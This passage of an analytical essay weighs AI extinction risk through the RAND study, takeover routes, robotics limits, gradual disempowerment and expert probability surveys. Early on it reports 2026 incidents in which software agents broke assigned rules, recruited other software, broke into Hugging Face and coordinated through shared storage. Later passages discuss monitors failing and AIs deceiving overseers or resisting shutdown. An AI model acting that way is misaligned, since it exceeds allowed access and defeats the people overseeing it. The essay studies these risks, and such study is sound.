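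Their remedies, though, would have helped in July. By OpenAI's account, its later monitoring system would have caught the agents in time, and agents without access to a shared storage service could not have used it to organise anything. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and even a mediocre control system helps people survive in its own scenario. It doubts that they would hold against a much cleverer AI, and borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's comparison that a good password will stop an ordinary thief but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies also check that their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks alignment is the equivalent for AI.

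Kapoor and Narayanan now favour resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, over restrictions on what companies may build. They point out that restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, and that people would get around them because AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. This is a good argument for hacking or fraud, where society can absorb a failure and improve, but it doesn't address the fear of a single failure that nobody recovers from.

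The two sides therefore disagree less about hospitals than about whether AI research will accelerate sharply inside a few companies. If it does, the decades Narayanan and Kapoor count on may shrink to months. Otherwise, society will probably get many chances to learn, and they will have been right about most of what matters. Chan and colleagues mention an intermediate possibility, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and hacking well before it is at everything else, and society uses the interval to prepare.

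### Which differences hold

Two of the five claims apply to earlier technologies as well. Szilard and the biologists warned about their own work, and nuclear war is just as hard to put a limit on.

The claim that superintelligence differs from earlier technologies because it would pursue its own ends holds in a limited form. In 2026, software agents broke rules they had been given, recruited other software to help, and did things no one had asked for. No bomb or factory has done that. Bacteria and toads also do things no one asked for, but without planning. But the agents were pursuing ends that came from their assigned tasks, and they did so clumsily.

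Generality would also set superintelligence apart from earlier technologies, if anyone achieves it. A machine better than people at nearly all intellectual work would be better at controlling machines, an ability no reactor or virus has. Current systems are not that capable, and by the best available estimate, the loop in which AI improves itself is too weak to be self-sustaining.

A first failure could rule out a second attempt only if the system were both misaligned and more capable than its overseers. If it were weaker, they would catch it, and if its aims were good, they would not need to. The agents in July were misaligned but not that capable, and OpenAI was able to stop them once it noticed, about a week after they broke into Hugging Face.

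## Whether machines could kill everyone, and whether they would need robots

A system that its overseers could not stop would still need a way to kill 8.3 billion people, and the last few thousand would be the hardest to reach. A disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity leaves 830 million people alive, and a second one as deadly leaves 83 million. It takes ten in a row to bring the expected number of survivors below one:

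8.3 billion × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.83.

Each disaster would probably also kill a smaller share of the people still alive than the one before, because the survivors would be those best protected. In 1918 American Samoa kept influenza out by quarantining ships and recorded no deaths from it, while the disease killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa.

Stored food would help as well. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at more than 800 million tonnes. At 225 kilograms per person per year, that would feed 83 million survivors for

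800 million / (0.225 × 83 million) ≈ 43 years,

if it kept that long and they could get to it. Much of it would spoil, and many survivors would be on the wrong continent, but they would not all starve at once.

Distance and stored food protect people from a temporary disaster, but they are far less useful if the whole planet becomes uninhabitable or an enemy keeps looking for survivors.

### What the RAND team found

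*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is a RAND study that Michael Vermeer and two colleagues published in May 2025. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Collapse and mass death short of extinction did not count. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate overheating of the planet, which they called malicious geoengineering.

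Their hypothesis held up best for nuclear weapons. They considered three ways AI might start a war: a government could put it in the chain of command, it could deceive leaders with false information, or it could take over the weapons itself. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction, even if all 12,000 or so warheads exploded. People are too spread out to target, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and burning cities would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. This result hardly depends on the dispute over nuclear winter, which is mostly about how many billions would starve.

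*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a September 2026 CNN story on Scripps News, says nuclear weapons are generally thought capable of killing all human life. The RAND analysis contradicts that. In the CNN story, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. That would hinder an AI trying to seize the controls, but not one that deceived the people in charge of them.

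The team was less sure about pathogens. It could not determine whether they were a likely route to extinction, but could not rule them out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The main obstacle was again the isolated survivors, whom an AI would have to find and kill after the pandemic. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that this kind of laboratory work is far more likely to fail than to succeed, and that existing laws already control the supplies well.

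Overheating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The powerful greenhouse gases that Vermeer described can last for hundreds or thousands of years. The study calls this "a true extinction threat", but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it. Somebody would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale without inspectors noticing.

The study concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

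1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Los Angeles Times column overstates the study's findings by citing it in support of a flat "No", because only the nuclear scenario clearly favoured the hypothesis.

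Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the dangerous gases and improve pandemic surveillance. Those measures would help whether the threat came from a machine or a government.

The first requirement is the most debatable. It makes sense for the three scenarios, since producing hundreds of megatons of a gas would have to be deliberate. But in the paperclip story people die as a side effect, much as sailors and their animals wiped out the dodo unintentionally. Nate Soares described the same danger to CNN, with computers in place of paperclips. The RAND team did not examine that route, which would require machines that could rebuild much of the Earth's surface and had goals that led them to do so.

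### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a Dutch non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million surrendered. The deaths came to

1,150 / 9 million ≈ 0.01 percent

of the population. Once an AI had that kind of control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

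A reader replied that this changes the question, because RAND had set out to study ways of killing everyone. The Observatory's point is still good, because isolated villages would seriously hinder an attacker who must strike once and quickly, but much less so a ruler with centuries to find them. Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easily an AI could take control, because the German army was already in the country when the bombs fell and stayed to enforce the surrender. An AI would also need people or robots to enforce a surrender.

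The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because such a system would find methods nobody has thought of. Xing calls this "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes laws.

A chess beginner can predict losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. But that prediction fails if the grandmaster starts with only a king, because a lone king can't checkmate, however skilled the player. Similarly, people need some idea of what resources a superintelligence would have before they can be confident that it would win.

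### Acting through people

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to take over, and that Hollywood has misled people into believing it would. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of other people to fight for them, not by being physically strong. An AI that can produce only words, pictures and sounds could do the same if it could entice or coerce enough people. It could also pay them with money stolen over the internet, as criminals already steal it.

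Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that AIs without bodies could be dangerous if there were enough of them. He imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about that, he says, and should worry equally about a large number of AIs. He estimates that the computers needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Unlike the people on the other planet, those copies would run on computers that people on Earth can switch off.

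Ord's examples support his claim about taking power better than they support a claim about extinction. The dictators' followers usually expected to gain something, and few would have knowingly helped to kill their own families. An AI that relied on human helpers to cause extinction would have to hide its purpose from them. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told CNN he could easily imagine this happening, because scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. A scientist following such advice may not know what the experiment is for. But fooling everyone needed for a years-long project involving many laboratories or factories is much harder.

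Current AI systems are not capable of a takeover, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

### Who would keep the machines running

Samuel Butler thought in 1863 that machines would look after people because they needed people to feed and repair them. The RAND team made a similar point about pandemics, writing that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". To keep running, a system would have to replace the labour of the people who maintain it before killing them.

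Electricity would be the first problem. Operators have to match supply to demand from minute to minute, many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and storms bring down power lines. Data centres have backup generators but typically store only enough diesel to run them for a few days. A small system with its own solar panels could last much longer.

The computers would also wear out. Meta reported that when it was training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected faults stopped the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty processors or their memory caused about 220 of the stoppages. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the processors failing each year, so after seven years without repairs

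0.91⁷ ≈ 52 percent

would still be working. This is probably too pessimistic, since a restart clears some faults. The processors might well outlast the power supply.

Making new computer chips would be much harder. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers, each of which needs materials, transport and skilled workers.

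The need for maintainers does not always protect people. A system could take control and keep the maintainers working until it had robots to replace them, so its need for them might delay extinction without preventing disempowerment. A system might also have no goal of surviving, or might be following the orders of someone who wanted everyone dead. In either case, the fourth RAND requirement seems too strict for the greenhouse gas scenario, because the gases would keep heating the planet after the last computer had stopped.

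### What robots can do in 2026

Factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, bringing the total in use to about 4.7 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding car doors, so they cannot drive to a substation and replace a transformer.

Humanoid robots are meant to do more general work, but there are very few of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and other firms' estimates were somewhat higher. By comparison, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people.

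There are few independent figures on how often humanoid robots break down. One of the more detailed accounts comes from a manufacturer, Figure, which tested its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure said the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, and failed most often at the forearm. Even if accurate, these numbers cover one repeated task in a building full of engineers. According to CNN's story, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, to consumers.

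These numbers could change quickly. If shipments doubled every year from 2025, then in 2036, when Evan Hubinger's decade ends, they would reach

13,000 × 2¹¹ ≈ 27 million a year.

That is small compared with a human workforce of more than 3 billion, though machines would not need farms, schools or hospitals. Soares worries about robots becoming able to build power plants and factories that produce more robots. At that point, he told CNN, they would be "a new mechanical life form", and people could no longer safely threaten to turn them off. A superintelligence might make this happen sooner by designing better robots, but it would still have to mine the metal and build the factories. Nobody has yet built a factory that runs and copies itself without people.

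In 2026, then, an AI could not kill everyone and still keep itself running. This is much more reassuring about the next few years than about the next few decades, because companies are working hard to build the machines it would need.

### Catastrophe without an attack

Some scenarios require no weapon, and nobody has to intend the outcome. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence as AI takes over their jobs. According to Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they also argue that AI-made material comes to dominate culture and may exploit people's weaknesses, and that governments run by AI become efficient but stop answering to voters. Each change makes the others harder to reverse.

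In 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a different slow route, which she calls accumulative risk. Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken the institutions that would normally help it recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

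Jedlička thinks both accounts leave out too much about how societies behave. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process down. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their living, and in the 1830s farm workers smashed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts in future, perhaps between people whose income depends on AI and people it has displaced.

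He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions. A change that goes unopposed in one may meet strikes or strict laws in another. People also react to what they expect, so a bank can fail because enough customers believe it is about to. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused in this way by the expectation that superhuman AI is coming, whether or not it arrives.

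If this criticism is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but people are not much safer. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues employers no longer do. Countries that restrict AI may also fall behind those that do not, and then come under pressure to copy them. The rival camps he describes are as speculative as the scenarios he criticises. His strongest point is that the two accounts do not explain why people would fail to resist while they still could.

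### Which routes end in extinction

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, so it would take a further disaster to kill the survivors. The RAND team pointed out that a small population is more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment leads to extinction only in its severe version, where machines outbid people for the land and energy that people need to live. That version also depends on robots, because they would have to do the farming, building and mining that people do now.

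RAND researchers disagree about whether extinction is the right test of the threat from AI. In a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, Nidhi Kalra stressed how resilient humans have been over millions of years, while Benjamin Boudreaux said that human deaths were only one way in which AI could threaten humanity's future.

| Route | Robots needed? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No | Very unlikely from the weapons alone |
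| Engineered pathogens | Probably, to reach the last survivors | Possible, but the RAND team could not say how likely |
| Gases that overheat the planet | Not if people could be tricked into making them | Yes, if anyone released enough |
| Takeover through human helpers | Not at first | Only if the system later killed people or let them die |
| Machines rebuilding the Earth for their own use | Yes | Yes, if nobody stopped them |
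| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, to replace physical labour | Only in the severe version |
| Accumulating harms | No | No, unless another disaster followed the collapse |

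## What the probability estimates are worth

Nobody has worked out how likely each of these routes is, but researchers have asked several thousand people for a single estimate covering them all. The answers range from almost zero to near certainty. Some of the best-known figures are older than their publication dates suggest, because surveys can take years to publish.

### What AI researchers answered

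The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent took part, or 2,778 people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what they said about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

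- When the question was about future AI advances in general, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
- When it was only about people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent.
- When it was about the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent.

The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the more specific question got the higher answer, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman asked forecasters about Poland. Part of the explanation may be that people like round numbers. If many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, a small difference between the two groups can move the median from 5 to 10.

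The same thing probably happened between 2023 and the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, about 10 percent responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more. The equivalent share in 2023 was

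(0.47 × 1,321 + 0.51 × 661 + 0.41 × 655) / 2,637 ≈ 47 percent.

The median doubled because the share of researchers who gave an estimate of 10 percent or higher rose by four or five percentage points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubling implies.

Even the newer answers predate the break-ins of 2026. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In a survey from December 2024, 34 percent preferred a slower pace, but the two surveys differ too much to measure a trend.

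The survey's 15 percent response rate raises the worry that frightened people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of fear, and their median estimate was also 5 percent. We still don't know what the other 85 percent would have said, but fear among those who replied is unlikely to have distorted the result much.

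Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for a probability of extinction encourages people to take the idea seriously. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents had already answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction. A more important problem here, which AI Impacts concedes, is that nobody can tell how much of each answer was about extinction rather than disempowerment. Some of the written comments suggest that the share for extinction was low.

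### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the estimates are now dated. The participants included 88 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events, and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

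Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters in the tournament gave a median 0.38 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the statistical uncertainty on the experts' figure runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

The groups still disagreed after months of argument. Superforecasters could say that people who study extinction chose the subject because they were already worried, and specialists could answer that many superforecasters had barely thought about AI before the tournament. Both suspicions are reasonable, and the tournament could not test either.

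In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

Since then the institute has run a regular panel that answers many questions about AI with checkable outcomes. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg concluded from the available forecasts that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds are worryingly high. A disaster at the 10 percent threshold would kill about 830 million people and leave roughly 7.5 billion alive, so even a high probability of one would be weak evidence that extinction is likely.

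| Who answered | When | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
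| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |

### How the audience and the wording move the answer

Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had used in 2023. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, and the median fell between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper gives several possible reasons why these estimates were higher than those in the AI Impacts survey, including small changes to the question and two years of progress in AI. The most likely reason is that people who attend an event on AI risk are already more worried about it than most.

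Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began publishing conversations with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that figure absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

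Some individual estimates cannot be compared with each other because they cover different periods or assume different conditions, and someone could hold all three of the following without contradiction. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who gave about 50 percent with no deadline. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers a decade.

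The word "catastrophe" causes similar confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a better than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, was enough to count as catastrophic.

People also handle very small probabilities badly. In one experiment by the tournament's organisers, respondents read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual, according to AI Impacts. At that ratio, 5 percent would become 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made such a mistake, because people who mean "almost never" would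 more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and because researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. That seems right for AI researchers, but the experiment is a good reason to be wary of polls of the general public.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with the other surveys, since a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

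*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. Their estimate agrees with the researchers' latest median, but this adds almost no evidence about the risk, because such models learn from text in which people discuss these same numbers.

### Multiplying six premises

A survey answer comes without its reasoning. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is more useful because he gave a separate probability for each step of his argument, assuming in each case that the earlier steps were true:

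| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

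The chance that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10 percent. That sounds like a major change of mind, but it need not have been. If each of the first five probabilities goes up by ten percentage points, the total becomes

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12.

If the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises is lowered by ten points instead, the total is about 1.8 percent. Few people could say whether their confidence in a premise is 40 percent or 50, yet differences of that size in each premise can move the total from 2 percent to 12. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed by far more. For the same argument, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent and Nate Soares gave more than 77 percent.

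Breaking an argument into steps can also push the estimate too low. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each stage, which multiplies out to roughly 2 percent. Trump won it. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the fifth should be much better than even. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

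Adding needless premises also lowers the estimate. Suppose a critic adds a seventh premise to Carlsmith's list, that nobody manages to switch the systems off, and gives it a 70 percent probability. The total drops from about 5.1 to 3.6 percent. But the fifth premise already assumes that humanity has permanently lost control, so the critic has counted the same obstacle twice.

The opposite error is to treat one chain as the whole risk. Carlsmith's covers only misaligned systems that seek power before 2070. It leaves out a person who uses AI to make a plague, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and everything that might happen after 2070. If each of these three added an independent 3 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

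1 − 0.95 × 0.97³ ≈ 13 percent.

The 3 percent figures are invented, and anyone can inflate the total probability by listing enough unlikely routes to extinction. Each new route needs its own evidence, just as each new obstacle does.

### Numbers without a record

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In their view, a probability deserves trust if it comes from comparable past cases, a tested model, or a person who has been right about similar questions. No past case is close enough to extinction by AI to serve as a good guide. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities as a model might, but each is a personal judgment, and multiplying them does not make them more reliable. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

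A record on other rare events would not help much either. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Most likely, none of them happens. But if the forecaster's figures had been right, the chance of seeing no disasters would still have been

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

So even after 100 forecasts, it would be hard to catch someone who overstated such risks a hundredfold.

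Michael Vermeer called these estimates "prophecies", and some of the people who give them more or less agree. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", though he also called 10 percent not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI Impacts sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. It defends publishing them mainly because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The surveys disproved that claim by showing that some were, which would be true even if every number they gave was wrong.

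In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave a probability of 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, thinks that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts agree on nothing. The spread is too wide to treat the median as a finding. The answers still count against confidence that extinction or disempowerment is negligible, or that it is likely, since most people who know the technology hold neither view.

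### Whether a decision needs a number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide whether to act even if no one can calculate the risk. AI Impacts describes policy decisions as bets on often unstated guesses about the future.

Take a safety measure that would cost the United States $1 trillion and reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. On that basis the measure is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above

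$1 trillion / (0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 0.3 percent.

A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no minister names a figure. The spending would be justified at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, but not at the 0.12 percent estimated by the sceptics of 2023.

The example also shows the limits of the reply. The government might reject the measure because it doubts that the risk would fall by a tenth, and that reduction is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. It might also object to giving officials so much power. A refusal could reflect any mix of these objections and the government's view of the risk, so nobody can infer a single probability from it.

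Officials can sometimes avoid relying on a probability estimate by choosing measures that are worthwhile at almost any plausible figure, such as Vermeer's proposals for better pandemic surveillance and tighter control of dangerous gases. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right but want a stronger justification for restrictions that come before any demonstrated harm. This is sensible, but how strong the justification should be depends partly on how likely the harm is, so officials would still need an estimate.

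One reader of Hanania's essay argued that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for much the same response, because both are far too high. Another pointed out that some forecasters may give a low figure because they expect governments to regulate AI. If governments treat those forecasts as a reason to regulate less, the forecasts no longer apply.

### How the forecasters have done so far

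Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but the participants in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts about the next few years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the ones whose dates had passed. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about one in ten, compared with about one in four for the experts.

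Both groups therefore underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. The people who made the most accurate short-term forecasts were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

AI researchers' predictions have been both too early and too late. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in both 2016 and 2023. For 15 of them, the 2023 forecast was for a later date, which suggests that researchers in 2016 had expected faster progress than they got. But researchers in 2023 thought AI was decades away from solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to the Los Angeles Times,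 a mathematician working on the problem has accused OpenAI of using his group's work, which the company denies.

People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger by a similar amount. A forecast of extinction is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by giving such AI an even chance of arriving by 2100. If its arrival now looks certain and nothing else has changed, the estimate doubles to 0.76 percent, still only a quarter of the AI experts' figure. Most of the gap must then come from the second factor, which mathematics contests don't measure. Faster progress could also raise the second factor by leaving less time for safety research, but by how much is another untested judgment.

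Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to events most of a century away. Waiting will not settle the argument either, because the median forecaster in each group thought AI was very unlikely to kill everyone by 2100.
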